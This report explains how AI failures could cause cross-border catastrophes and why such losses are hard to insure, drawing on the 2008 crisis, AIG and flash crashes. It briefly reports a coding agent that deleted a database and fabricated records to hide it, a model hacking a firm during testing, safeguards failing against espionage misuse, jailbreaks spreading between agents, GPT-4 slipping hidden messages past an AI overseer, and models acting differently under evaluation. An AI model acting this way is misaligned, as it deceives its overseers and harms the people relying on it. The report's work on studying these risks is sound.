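# Cross-border catastrophic risk from AI failures in finance, cybersecurity and biology, and why it is hard to insure

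## What a cross-border AI catastrophe is, and how insurance spreads loss

A cross-border AI catastrophe is a failure of an AI system, or of its safeguards, that causes severe harm in many countries within a short time. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, raised the prospect in a letter to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20 group of major economies before they met in Asheville, North Carolina, at the end of August 2026. He wrote, "The risks associated with frontier AI will not respect national borders" (quoted in Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*, and Roland, 2026, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*). Frontier AI means general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time.

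Bailey was writing as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 set up in 2009, after the financial crisis, to watch for risks that could spread from country to country. The FSB brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G20 countries and from Hong Kong, Singapore, Spain and Switzerland, so a warning from its chair reaches most of the people who write the world's financial rules. The FSB has no founding treaty and its decisions do not bind its members, so it relies on what it calls "moral suasion and peer pressure".

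According to the summary of the letter on the FSB's website (FSB, 2026), the main worry about frontier AI is that it could change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks enough to undermine confidence across the whole financial system. Banks everywhere buy technology from a small number of suppliers, so Bailey asked firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, quotes this phrase alongside a worst case from the British government's National Risk Register, in which attackers overwrite the data on the hard drives of financial infrastructure. Restoring the systems could take years, and customers who no longer trusted their account balances might rush to withdraw their money.

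Bailey also wrote that many jurisdictions have no protocols for managing the development, release and deployment of advanced models. The FSB has limited power to close that gap because its members are financial authorities, with little say over the companies that build the models. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reports that in October Bailey sent the G20 a finished set of sound practices for adopting AI responsibly, but these concern the use of AI in the financial system.

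### What counts as one, and what could cause it

The definition excludes slow changes, such as a decline in office work over a decade, however large they become. It also excludes a crash in AI companies' share prices caused by disappointing profits, because a bad investment is not a failure of an AI system. Bailey also warned the G20 about that danger, pointing to heavy borrowing by investors, high valuations and cross-investment between AI companies and large technology corporations. However, a catastrophic AI failure could set off such a crash, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) points out. This report on AI insurance has more than thirty contributors from insurers, brokers, universities and AI companies. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in seeing the AI insurance market grow.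 That is a reason for caution where the report is optimistic about what such a market could do.

A catastrophe could result from a malfunction, an agent that pursues a goal its operators did not intend, or misuse that safeguards should have stopped.

Malfunction is the most familiar kind of AI failure. Air Canada's customer-service chatbot described a refund policy that did not exist, and the airline had to honour the discount after a passenger brought a case. Nobody had attacked the chatbot, and it was doing the job the airline had given it, but badly.

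Unintended goals are mainly a problem with AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal by taking actions, such as running code or placing orders, with little human supervision. A customer of the software company Replit told its coding agent to freeze all changes. The agent deleted a live database and then made up about 4,000 records, which concealed the deletion. Trout and colleagues class this as an alignment failure, meaning the system pursued something other than what its developer or customer wanted. They use the term whether the agent misunderstood its instructions or worked against them. A far more serious case came in July 2026, when an OpenAI model undergoing a security test hacked the technology firm Hugging Face.

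Misuse occurs when a user directs an AI system to do something harmful and it complies. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reportedly caught Chinese state-backed hackers using Claude to automate espionage against dozens of targets around the world. Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work without human intervention. Anthropic did not want Claude to do this, but its safeguards failed to make the model refuse or to alert the company sooner.

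None of these events was a catastrophe. The chatbot and the coding agent each harmed a single company, and although the espionage campaign crossed borders, its harm was well below the severity the definition requires. But they show that the underlying flaw can be quite ordinary. A wrong answer about refunds cost one airline a discount, but a comparable error in software that thousands of banks or hospitals run could do far more harm.

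Investigators may also struggle to tell the causes apart. Suppose a bank's AI system starts giving customers false information. The event is a malfunction if the system's instructions were faulty, but misuse if an outsider slipped hostile instructions into a document the system read or corrupted the model's training data. These causes all look the same from the outside. Trout and colleagues complain that an inquiry that stops at "the chatbot hallucinated" misses these differences, although each cause calls for a different remedy.

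They also describe failures that arise only when agents interact. In one study, two agents faced the same scam and each correctly judged it to be fake. Neither then checked independently. They agreed with each other and became overconfident about the safety of the system they were overseeing. These failures fit best under malfunction, although an engineer who examined either agent alone might find nothing wrong with it.

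### Two meanings of "catastrophic"

Insurers and AI policy writers use "catastrophic" for events of very different sizes. In insurance, a catastrophic risk is a rare event that costs roughly hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Many people in AI policy reserve the word for harm to whole societies, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure or an attack with a biological weapon. Trout and colleagues keep the insurers' usage and call the larger events "societal-scale risks", with a rule-of-thumb threshold of $50 billion. The two thresholds are about a hundredfold apart, so a statement such as "insurers can cover catastrophic AI risk" may be true under one definition and false under the other. Trout and colleagues estimate that private insurers could bear a loss in the low tens of billions of dollars, though with some strain. Beyond that, they expect that most of the money would have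 to come from governments.

Some past disasters suggest how large the losses could be. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $150 billion in today's money in direct losses and lost economic output. Destroyed property made up only $42 billion of that. Direct, health-related losses from COVID-19 came to more than $10 trillion in the United States alone.

This report uses "catastrophe" as policy writers do, to mean severe harm to many societies at about the same time. The dollar figure is a guide but doesn't decide whether an event counts, because financial losses can be small when many people die and large when nobody does. Losses that are catastrophic only in the insurers' sense still matter as evidence, because insurers have records of them.

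### How insurance works

An insurance policy replaces a large, uncertain loss with a small, certain cost. The policyholder pays a premium in advance, usually every year, and the insurer promises to pay if a specified type of loss occurs. First-party insurance covers damage to the policyholder's own property, systems or income. Liability insurance covers what the policyholder owes to others it has harmed. The Replit customer's lost database would fall under first-party insurance, if the customer had any, and the Air Canada passenger's claim would fall under liability insurance.

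Insurers can make such promises because they pool many risks. Imagine 1,000 small shops, each with a 1% chance each year of a fire that costs $100,000. Few of them could pay for one from savings. An insurer that covers all 1,000 can expect about ten fires and $1 million in claims a year. A premium of $1,000 per shop would pay the claims in an average year, and a slightly higher one would also cover staff, profit and years with more fires than average. The number of fires will vary, but it will seldom be very far from ten, as long as a fire in one shop doesn't make fires in the others more likely.

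Insurers limit how much of a loss they cover. A policy limit is the most the insurer will pay, often for all of a year's claims combined, and the policyholder bears any loss above it. If a fire does $100,000 of damage to a shop and the limit is $60,000, the owner has to find the other $40,000. Most policies also have a deductible, which is the first part of each loss and is paid by the policyholder. One purpose is to reduce moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss.

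Even a well-run pool has bad years, so insurers hold risk capital as well as reserves. Reserves pay for the claims an insurer expects, and risk capital pays for claims that exceed expectations. Regulators set a minimum for risk capital, typically enough to survive a year so bad that it should come only once in two centuries. The investors who supply this capital want a return on it, even though it may sit unused for decades, and policyholders pay for that return in their premiums. Premiums for cover against a rare and enormous loss can therefore be far higher than the average annual loss.

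Insurance suits some risks much better than others. Trout and colleagues' conditions for an insurable risk include many separate, similar and independent policyholders; losses that are accidental and have a definite time, place, cause and amount; a calculable chance of loss; and a premium that customers can afford. They treat insurability as a matter of degree, and insurers do cover risks that don't fully meet these conditions. Losses from criminal misuse of AI can still count as accidental if the policyholder is the victim, just as a break-in is an accident for the shop that is robbed. But insurers find crime hard to price or reduce, and Trout and colleagues acknowledge that insurance is no substitute for the police.

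### From Florida to Japan, and what happens when every region suffers at once

Hurricane losses don't meet the condition of independence, at least locally. A storm that damages one house in Tampa probably damages its neighbours too, and an insurer that covers only Florida may receive most of a decade's claims in a single week. If it had to hold enough capital by itself to pay that week's claims, few customers could afford its premiums.

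Insurers usually spread their own risk by buying reinsurance, which is insurance that takes on part of that risk, either for a whole class of policies or for a single large one. Reinsurers operate worldwide and try to cover disasters that are unrelated to one another.

In an example with invented figures, a reinsurer sells cover to local insurers against hurricanes in Florida, earthquakes in Japan, winter storms in northern Europe, floods in Australia and earthquakes in Chile. The insurers in each place together pay it $100 million a year, and it promises them up to $800 million if their disaster happens. In a year without a disaster, the reinsurer collects $500 million and pays nothing, so its capital grows. Then a hurricane strikes Florida and it owes the full $800 million. It pays $500 million from that year's premiums, including the $100 million from Japan, and the other $300 million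 from its capital.

Part of what a homeowner in Osaka pays for insurance thus goes through a local insurer and then the reinsurer to a roofer in Tampa. In return, money would flow the other way after an earthquake in Japan. Both sides pay less than they would if each region had to save for its own worst year.

This arrangement depends on the five disasters rarely happening in the same year. If the reinsurer holds $1.1 billion in capital, it can pay for two of them in one year. If all five happened, it would owe $4 billion and have $1.6 billion, leaving $2.4 billion of valid claims unpaid. This is unlikely with natural disasters, because a hurricane in Florida doesn't make an earthquake in Chile more likely.

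An AI failure, by contrast, need not be confined to one region. If companies in Tampa, Osaka and Santiago all run their operations on the same model, a defect in it can stop them on the same day, so the reinsurer is no longer protected by the distance between them. Insurers call this accumulation risk, meaning that one event triggers claims on many of their policies. Trout and colleagues note that such exposures can look independent when an insurer examines its policies one at a time, and that the link appears only when it considers them together. Buying cover from other reinsurers would not solve the problem if their customers depended on the same model.

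Insurers keep much of the capital that backs their policies in bonds, shares and other investments. A hurricane in one state barely affects the value of those investments, but an AI failure serious enough to frighten investors could reduce it just as the claims arrived, even for insurers that had never sold a policy connected to AI. Victims or taxpayers would then bear whatever losses the insurers could not pay. If the damage were spread across forty countries and the faulty system came from one, it is far from obvious which country's taxpayers would pay.

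## How one failure becomes many, and the comparison with financial crises

The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 started in the American housing market and ended with governments in North America and Europe rescuing banks. People still argue about who was to blame. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission blamed excessive borrowing, risky investments and a lack of transparency, but only its six Democratic members supported that conclusion (PropertyCasualty360, 2011). How the losses spread is less controversial, and much of the writing on large AI failures draws on that explanation. Many institutions held similar assets, so a single fall in prices hurt them all (common exposure). Distress then passed from one institution to the next through unpaid debts and withdrawals (contagion), and each institution's efforts to protect itself made things worse for the others (feedback). AI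 has a counterpart to each of these mechanisms, and the closest match is for common exposure.

### The same assets, the same models

A bond backed by thousands of mortgages looks safe as long as borrowers default for unrelated reasons, such as illness or divorce. When house prices fell across the United States, borrowers defaulted together, and everyone who owned such bonds lost money at the same time. The owners included insurers as well as banks. *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2014) compared the insurer American International Group (AIG) with several large financial firms and found that its exposure to real estate was about as heavy as that of Citigroup and Bank of America.

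When firms share an AI model, a flaw in it can reach all of them at once. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) describe this mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They are Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, and they chose their figures as illustrations, not forecasts. In their mathematical model, adding more agents averages out the mistakes peculiar to each one, but the average loss in the worst cases never drops below a certain floor because a flaw in the shared AI model affects every agent.

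An experiment in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) suggests that a group of identical agents is little or no more accurate than one. Ten agents running on the same model bet on the answers to questions. The group was right 67.6% of the time, while one agent working alone was right 70.2% of the time. The group should have beaten any single member if their errors had been independent, but the errors were correlated. Under a standard formula, N equally good forecasters whose errors have a correlation of ρ are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. At a correlation of 0.68, roughly what the experiment found for copies of the same model, ten agents are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones, and a thousand to less than 1.5.

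Using models from different companies makes shared failures less likely, but perhaps by less than one would hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These figures probably overstate the problem, because when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, whether or not they share training data. Stronger evidence comes from studies cited in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), which found that models from different providers pick the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. Overlapping training data is one likely reason.

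### How many firms depend on the same few providers

According to Trout and colleagues, over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A model provider is a company whose general-purpose model other firms build their products on. The estimate comes from Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that has invested heavily in Anthropic, as TechBriefly (2025) notes. An earlier Menlo survey of 150 technical decision-makers, from summer 2025, put Anthropic's market share at 32%, OpenAI's at 25% and Google's at 20%, or 77% in total. According to heise online's *Changing of the guard*, those figures cover larger US companies and financially successful AI start-ups and leave out consumer products. They are therefore weak evidence of how much banks and government ministries in other countries depend on the same providers.

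Another venture capital firm, a16z, found that OpenAI alone received about 56% of companies' spending on models. The two surveys disagree widely about which company leads, but both show a few companies dominating the market. Trout and colleagues also weaken their own figure by listing the share of agents that rely on the same three providers among the things nobody systematically tracks. The evidence is too limited to support an estimate much more precise than "most of the market".

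A large market share also doesn't imply a large potential loss, since a model that drafts marketing emails can fail without much harm. FSB (2025), the Financial Stability Board's October report on financial firms' reliance on a few critical AI suppliers, identifies criticality, concentration and substitutability as the features that matter. These are roughly how much depends on the service, how many firms share it and how easily they could switch. QA Financial quotes the report as finding "apparently limited use for critical functions" of generative AI at financial firms. If that was right, the exposure in finance was still modest at the time. However, the FSB also acknowledges that a lack of data makes dependence on outside suppliers particularly hard to monitor, so supervisors might not notice it growing.

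### How trouble passes from one system to another

A financial crisis spreads through debt and fear. When a firm cannot pay its lenders, they are left short of money to pay their own lenders. Depositors and other short-term creditors see this and rush to withdraw their money before it runs out, which can cause a bank to fail when it would otherwise have survived.

AI agents are linked by messages. They hand tasks to one another and read one another's output, so an error can spread from one agent to the next. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, they tested how many factual questions the model could still answer from the text. It answered about 96% correctly at the start and under 60% by the eighth rewrite, even though nobody had tampered with the text. A newer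 model would surely lose less, but the loss would accumulate in the same way.

Malicious instructions can spread faster, because each agent that receives them can pass them to several others. Hammond and colleagues describe work by Gu and colleagues in which a single doctored image made an agent ignore its safeguards and then spread through routine exchanges between agents. In simulated networks of up to a million agents, the number of steps needed to compromise all of them grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of infected agents doubles at each step, a million takes about twenty steps. Other researchers have done something similar with text alone. These were all demonstrations, and Trout and colleagues know of no such attack that has persisted or caused a major loss.

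Like a disease, an outbreak dies out if each compromised agent compromises fewer than one other on average. Nagaraj and Lee find that dividing a network into segments, and running different models in different segments, can lower that average. But agents take instructions in ordinary language, so a compromised agent may be able to persuade another to take a harmful action without any technical access to it, and cutting the technical links between segments would not prevent this.

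### Forced sales and other feedback

The best-known feedback loop of the crisis involved borrowed money. Suppose a fund holds assets worth 100 and owes 95. The remaining 5 is its equity, the part that belongs to its investors, so its assets are 20 times its equity. Its lenders will not let that ratio rise.

Now prices fall by 1%. The assets are worth 99, the debt is still 95, and the equity has shrunk to 4. At 20 times leverage, equity of 4 supports assets of only 80, so the fund must sell 19, almost a fifth of what it owns, and use the money to repay debt.

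If other funds hold the same assets and have borrowed as heavily, they all sell at the same time. Say this pushes prices down by another 1%. The fund loses 0.8 on its remaining 80, its equity drops to 3.2, and it has to sell a further 15.2. Each round takes another fifth of its equity, even though nothing about the assets has changed except that people are selling them. The damage comes from leverage, since a fund with assets worth twice its equity would have had to sell only 1 after the first fall, and a fund without debt would not have had to sell anything.

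AI agents can produce loops of this kind whenever one agent's action changes what another sees. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept raising their prices in response to each other until a biology textbook was listed at about $24 million. Early in 2023, users coaxed Microsoft's Bing chatbot into playing an "evil" character and posted the results online. Trout and colleagues report that the chatbot then found those posts when it searched the web, which apparently made the character easier to bring out again. Neither loop did much harm, but similar loops in financial markets have caused sudden crashes.

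### Sorting the risks, and how groups of agents fail

Trout and colleagues sort accumulation risks by what links the policyholders. A single point of failure is something many policyholders depend on, such as a model provider, a cloud company or a popular application. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply roughly 60% of the AI agent economy's computing, storage and networking, and one flaw that could leak customer data affected every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce software. A correlation risk can affect policyholders with no common supplier. For example, a court ruling that widens liability for AI harms could raise claims against hundreds of unconnected firms, as could a trick that defeats the safeguards of every model. Trout and colleagues use "systemic" only for harm that emerges from the interactions of many agents.

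Malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent are classed under correlation, although they behave more like contagion. The distinction is still useful to an insurer, which can ask customers which provider they use and limit how many customers of each provider it covers. It has no similar way of counting its exposure to a future court ruling or to the behaviour of a million interacting agents.

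Hammond and colleagues divide this last group of failures by the agents' goals. Miscoordination occurs when agents want the same thing but choose incompatible actions. In one of their experiments, two models had to clear the road for an emergency vehicle. One had been trained on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. They failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Either model would have worked in its own country, so the result is discouraging for systems that must work across borders.

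Conflict, as they define it, covers any case in which agents with different goals reach a result that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. When Piatti and colleagues put language models in charge of shared fisheries, pastures and pollution, even the most advanced kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Conflict is the category closest to a bank run. An AI assistant that moves its owner's savings at the first sign of a better or safer account is doing its job, but if millions do so at once, they could bring down a bank.

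Collusion means that agents cooperate where people want them to compete. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and in places with two competitors their margins rose by 28%, which strongly suggests the algorithms had learned to keep prices high. Collusion would be more dangerous where one AI system supervises another. In an experiment by Motwani and colleagues, GPT-4 got a hidden message past an AI overseer in 26% of attempts, and it did better than weaker models.

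Trout and colleagues note that the odd behaviour seen so far in multi-agent systems has neither lasted long nor caused catastrophic losses. This is only mildly reassuring, because they also expect that no more than fifty people worldwide study multi-agent failures full-time.

### What holds the damage back

Several features of the AI industry make a simultaneous failure less likely. Each provider runs several families of models, such as small fast ones and slower ones that reason at length, and these tend to fail in different ways. Trout and colleagues say that most developers of AI applications also keep a second provider as a backup. Figures quoted by a16z are consistent with this. In a panel of about 1,000 companies, around 85% used OpenAI and 55% used Anthropic, so at least 40% used both, though not necessarily as backups for each other.

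A backup is most useful when the main model stops working altogether, because everyone notices, and much less useful when the model keeps running but gives subtly wrong answers. Backups could also lack capacity. If three providers had equal shares and one failed, the other two would each have to handle 50% more work. Trout and colleagues want standard arrangements for rerouting this demand, and they note that model providers, unlike the big cloud companies, have no long record of staying online.

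Fast patching also helps. Developers rebuild large parts of their AI systems every few months, so a hidden flaw has less time to harm people. In 2025, OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, and users found that it reinforced people's delusions. The company reversed the change within a week, although a fast update had also delivered the flaw to all of those users.

The most dependable protection may be to do part of the work without a language model. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system in which 21 agents each construct a portfolio by a different method. The paper warns that if all the agents run on one model, their apparent variety could be "a single hidden bet". It recommends mixing models from several sources and adding conventional optimisation software, whose results do not depend on a language model.

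### AIG, the insurer that became part of the crisis

AIG had also made a hidden bet by selling credit default swaps, contracts that work like insurance on a bond, with the seller making up the difference if the bond does not pay. By the end of 2007 AIG had sold them on $527 billion of debt, including $78 billion of bundled securities backed largely by real estate. The swaps on those securities caused most of the trouble. Dealers usually buy swaps as well as sell them, so that gains on one side offset losses on the other, but AIG only sold. It considered the risk of loss insignificant, and according to McDonald and Paulson it had designed the protection so that its models showed no loss, with 99.85% confidence, in a scenario based on the worst recession since the Second World War.

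The law did not treat the swaps as insurance, so state insurance regulators had no authority over them. The inquiry commission thought this mattered a great deal. Insurance Journal's *What the Financial Crisis Commission Concluded About AIG’s Failure* (2011) reports that insurance rules would have forced AIG to hold adequate reserves and barred it from contracts that required collateral.

Collateral demands brought the crisis forward. Under many of its contracts, AIG had to hand over money as security when the insured assets lost enough value, even if none had yet defaulted. Goldman Sachs demanded almost $2 billion in July 2007, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street's Golden Goose* (2011). That November, AIG was still telling investors that it was "highly unlikely" to lose any money on the swaps, according to a ProPublica timeline. The rating agencies downgraded AIG on 15 September 2008.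 Some contracts required more collateral after a downgrade, and counterparties' total demands rose by $8.6 billion from the previous trading day.

A different part of AIG faced something very like a bank run. It had lent out bonds belonging to AIG's life insurance companies in exchange for cash, and had put about two-thirds of that cash into mortgage-backed and similar securities. The borrowers could return the bonds and ask for their cash at short notice. Between 12 and 30 September they asked for $24 billion. AIG could not raise that much by selling the securities, because hardly anyone wanted them.

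The Federal Reserve stepped in on 16 September. It initially committed $85 billion, and the rescue put a total of $160 billion at risk, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Congressional Oversight Panel's 20/20 Hindsight On AIG* (2010). Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that Federal Reserve officials became acutely aware of AIG's condition only that month, although warning signs began to appear a year earlier.

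AIG's failure might not have ruined its customers. McDonald and Paulson calculate that the six banks to which it owed the most collateral would each have lost less than 10% of their equity directly. The greater danger was that banks suddenly left without protection might sell assets in a hurry and set off the spiral described above. AIG's ordinary policyholders were at risk too. Several of its largest life insurers appear to have been insolvent without the rescue money, though the state regulator Eric Dinallo argued at the time that they were sound.

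An insurer that covered thousands of firms against the failure of one model provider would be making a similarly lopsided bet. An ordinary policy pays after a loss and does not require collateral whenever a loss looks more likely, so the insurer would probably not run out of cash in the same way, but it would still owe all of its customers at once.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The Federal Reserve could save AIG because the company urgently needed money, and a central bank can create money. Lending to a sound bank that is short of cash stops the forced sales and gives it time to recover. AIG's problem was not only a shortage of cash, since some of its mortgage securities later suffered real losses, but the loan stopped the collapse. A loan may not be able to repair the damage from an AI failure. It cannot stop a pathogen that has started to spread, or restore corrupted records if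 no clean copy exists. Money can pay for vaccines and engineers, but both take time, and people may die in the meantime.

An AI failure also doesn't need leverage to do damage. When the software that schedules a hospital's operations breaks down, the hospital is just as helpless whether or not it has debt. Bank supervisors can find many of the weak points in finance by reading balance sheets, but balance sheets don't show which firms rely on which AI model.

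AI failures can also spread faster than financial crises. Fourteen months passed between Goldman's demand for collateral and AIG's rescue, and officials still felt unprepared. Malicious instructions can spread as fast as AI agents exchange messages, which might leave officials no time to meet.

Unlike a recession, an AI failure can also involve an attacker, who looks for the weakest defence and changes tactics when that defence improves. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a widely used model is an especially attractive target, because the reward for breaking it grows with the number of users while the effort needed to find a flaw may not.

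The comparison can also make AI failures look worse than they are. A provider can often withdraw a faulty model and restore the previous version, whereas nobody could recall a bad mortgage. If the only damage is lost working time, it may end once the service returns. The comparison with 2008 is most misleading for failures that engineers can reverse within hours and for those that nobody can reverse.

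### Which of the bank regulator's tools would work

Stress tests carry over best from finance to AI. A supervisor describes a severe event, such as a week without the largest model provider or a month in which its model gave slightly wrong answers, and asks whether a firm would survive it. Trout and colleagues want risk modellers to attach loss estimates to such scenarios, as they already do for cyberattacks. Nagaraj and Lee see particular value in the reverse stress test, which starts from the firm's ruin and works back to possible causes, because nobody can list all the dangerous AI scenarios in advance. Stress tests can still miss the danger, as when AIG tested its bet against a terrible recession and found no problem. Tests on the AI models themselves have a further weakness, because a model that detects an evaluation may behave differently than it would in use.

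A supervisor would also have trouble finding the right firm to test. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that regulation normally assumes a firm understands and controls the risks it takes. With autonomous AI, the developer knows the model's weaknesses, while the bank knows what it is using the model for. The paper concludes that regulators need to oversee firms along the supply chain, and that supervision after the event no longer manages the risk effectively.

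Concentration limits can be adapted from banking to AI, but they would have to apply to the whole sector. In banking, they cap how much a bank can lose on a single borrower. The AI equivalent would require each firm to spread important work across several providers. But if every bank split its work between the same two providers, each would comply and the system would remain concentrated. A sector-wide limit would require data on which firms use which providers. Regulators could also encourage alternatives. A-Team Insight reports that the FSB sees some promise in smaller providers and in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

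Circuit breakers like those that halt trading when prices move too sharply could also work for feedback between agents. Hammond and colleagues suggest enforced pauses, or a return to earlier settings, when a group of agents starts to behave abnormally. But unlike a stock exchange, a network of agents belonging to thousands of companies in dozens of countries has no operator who can halt it. Halting it would also disrupt any hospitals and payment systems that depended on it. And a pause comes too late if an agent has already done something irreversible. Nagaraj and Lee prove that, in their model, no amount of monitoring or intervention changes the chance of an irreversible disaster, though this follows largely from their assumption that no check can catch the fatal action in time. They propose ensuring that agents are never able to take such actions.

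Capital buffers carry over least from banking to AI. They work in banking because losses and capital are both sums of money, so a dollar of one cancels a dollar of the other. Nagaraj and Lee argue that harm from AI agents has no such common unit, since there is no exchange rate between a leaked medical file and a mistaken payment, and a reserve cannot make the file secret again. Capital would still let insurers pay claims and stay in business. But it could not undo the harm to victims of an outbreak, whereas a bank with enough capital can absorb a bad loan so that only its shareholders lose money.

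## Automated agents in finance that act alike

Trading programs caused serious accidents long before language models were used to trade. In May 2010 many firms' programs reacted to one another, and American share prices collapsed for a few minutes. In August 2012 a single firm's program malfunctioned and nearly bankrupted the firm. AI agents could cause either kind of accident, but one involving many firms, as in 2010, is more dangerous to the financial system.

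### The flash crash and Knight Capital

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling because of worries about Greece's debt. According to a joint inquiry by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an asset manager then began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and were soon passing them back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This trading counted as volume, so the asset manager's program sold faster even though there were few real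 buyers.

At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, on the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped the fall in futures by halting trading for five seconds, after which buyers returned. Individual shares took longer to recover because many of the firms that normally quote prices had paused their systems. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000, and the authorities later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. A British trader pleaded guilty to manipulating the same futures market, but economists still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

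Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of American shares. On 1 August 2012 it started using new software that its engineers had installed on seven servers but not on an eighth. On that server, incoming orders set off an old program that nobody had deleted. The SEC found that Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders. As losses grew and staff looked for the fault, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which set off the old program there too. The trading stopped only when they shut the system down. Knight lost more than $460 million and needed a $400 million rescue within days. The wider market was largely unharmed, since much of what Knight lost went to the traders on the other side.

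### How a run could spread across several countries

A market is liquid if people can sell quickly without pushing the price down much. Agents that act alike can use up that liquidity. Suppose a news service falsely reports that a large European bank has missed a payment. Trading agents at funds in London, New York and Singapore receive the report within seconds. They run on two or three underlying models, and nearly all of them sell the bank's shares and bonds, along with those of similar banks.

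Lending agents at other banks also respond by reducing what European banks can borrow overnight or by demanding more collateral. Treasury agents, which manage companies' spare cash, move deposits out of the bank and into government debt. Each step is a reasonable precaution for the firm that takes it.

Market makers, the firms that quote prices at which they will buy and sell, now receive almost nothing but sell orders. They offer lower prices for smaller amounts, and some stop quoting altogether, so the price falls sharply. The agents take the fall as new evidence for the report, and those that had held back start to sell as well. Funds that have borrowed heavily must sell in any case, as described earlier.

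All this could take a few minutes. A risk manager in London might need longer than that to find out whether the report is true and reach someone with the authority to switch the agent off. In Singapore it is already evening, and the staff who could respond may have gone home. If European exchanges suspend the bank's shares, agents can still sell its bonds, or the shares of similar banks in New York. By the time the bank denies the report, it may have lost so many deposits that it really cannot make its payments.

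In *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (2024), the economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann describe a financial crisis as a choice between running and staying. If the others stay, a firm that also stays avoids selling at a loss and may be able to buy cheaply. If the others run, the firm that sells first gets the best price and the one that stays loses most. Each firm's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the others to do. They think AI could calm some shocks, because agents may work out sooner that staying is safe. But if the agents conclude that others will run, a crisis that once took days or weeks could be over in minutes or hours. Danielsson and Uthemann want authorities to have their own AI systems, and lending facilities that open automatically under conditions set in advance, since officials may not have time to meet. However, firms could take more risk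 if they knew exactly when the central bank would lend.

### When selling feeds on itself

A simple calculation shows how such a cascade can get out of hand. Suppose each sale triggers b further sales on average. One initial sale then leads to b more, those lead to b² more, and so on. As long as b is below 1, the expected total is

1 + b + b² + b³ + … = 1/(1 − b).

At b = 0.5 the total is 2, twice the original sale, and at b = 0.9 it is 10. Once b reaches 1, each sale triggers another on average, and the expected total has no upper limit. In a real market, the selling would then stop only when the sellers ran out of assets or somebody closed the market.

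Small changes in b matter much more near the threshold. Raising b from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the expected total from 2 to about 2.2, whereas raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 increases it from 10 to 20. Outcomes also vary widely around the average. If the number of further sales each sale triggers follows a Poisson distribution, a common model for random events, then even at b = 0.9 about 41% of initial sales trigger none, and a supervisor who watched a few of those could easily conclude that the market was safe.

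Agents that act alike raise b, because a sale that triggers one of them is likely to trigger the rest. Speed also raises b if agents can react several times before a human buyer has looked at the price. Buyers who step in when prices fall reduce b.

### From one firm's model to a population of agents

Banks already have rules for model risk, the danger that a firm makes bad decisions because its model is wrong or staff misuse it. Under American guidance from 2011, banks should have competent, independent people look for flaws in a model and keep monitoring it while it is in use. Nagaraj and Lee argue that this approach works at the wrong level for AI agents.

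Banks calculate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the money that would be lost in a default, and the amount owed. An adapted version of this formula calculates the expected harm from an agent by multiplying the probability of a harmful action, its severity, and the agent's "blast radius", meaning how much it can affect.

The formula leaves out whether agents fail together. In a hypothetical example, an agent controls $50 million and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disastrous trade that would lose 20% of it, or $10 million. The expected harm is $10,000 a year. If 1,000 firms each use such an agent and the agents fail independently, about one fails in an average year and the industry loses about $10 million. If the agents all share one flaw that makes them fail together, the industry most likely loses nothing for centuries and then loses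 $10 billion in a single year. The industry's expected harm is $10 million a year in both cases, and every firm's risk report contains the same $10,000, so a supervisor who read all 1,000 reports could not tell whether the industry was exposed to the $10 billion loss.

Nagaraj and Lee describe how agents can fail together even when they share no model. Agents increasingly respond to one another's output, and if they defer to one another more under stress, they move together just when disagreement would be most useful. In the cascade formula, a market might have b = 0.5 on a quiet day and 0.9 in a panic, so anyone using measurements from quiet days would estimate the cascade in a panic at one-fifth of its true size. Nagaraj and Lee therefore call for diversity in the environment where agents interact. In a market, that might mean agents that use different news services or act at different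 intervals. How often real trading agents defer to one another is unknown.

### Why agents that usually disagree could still fail together

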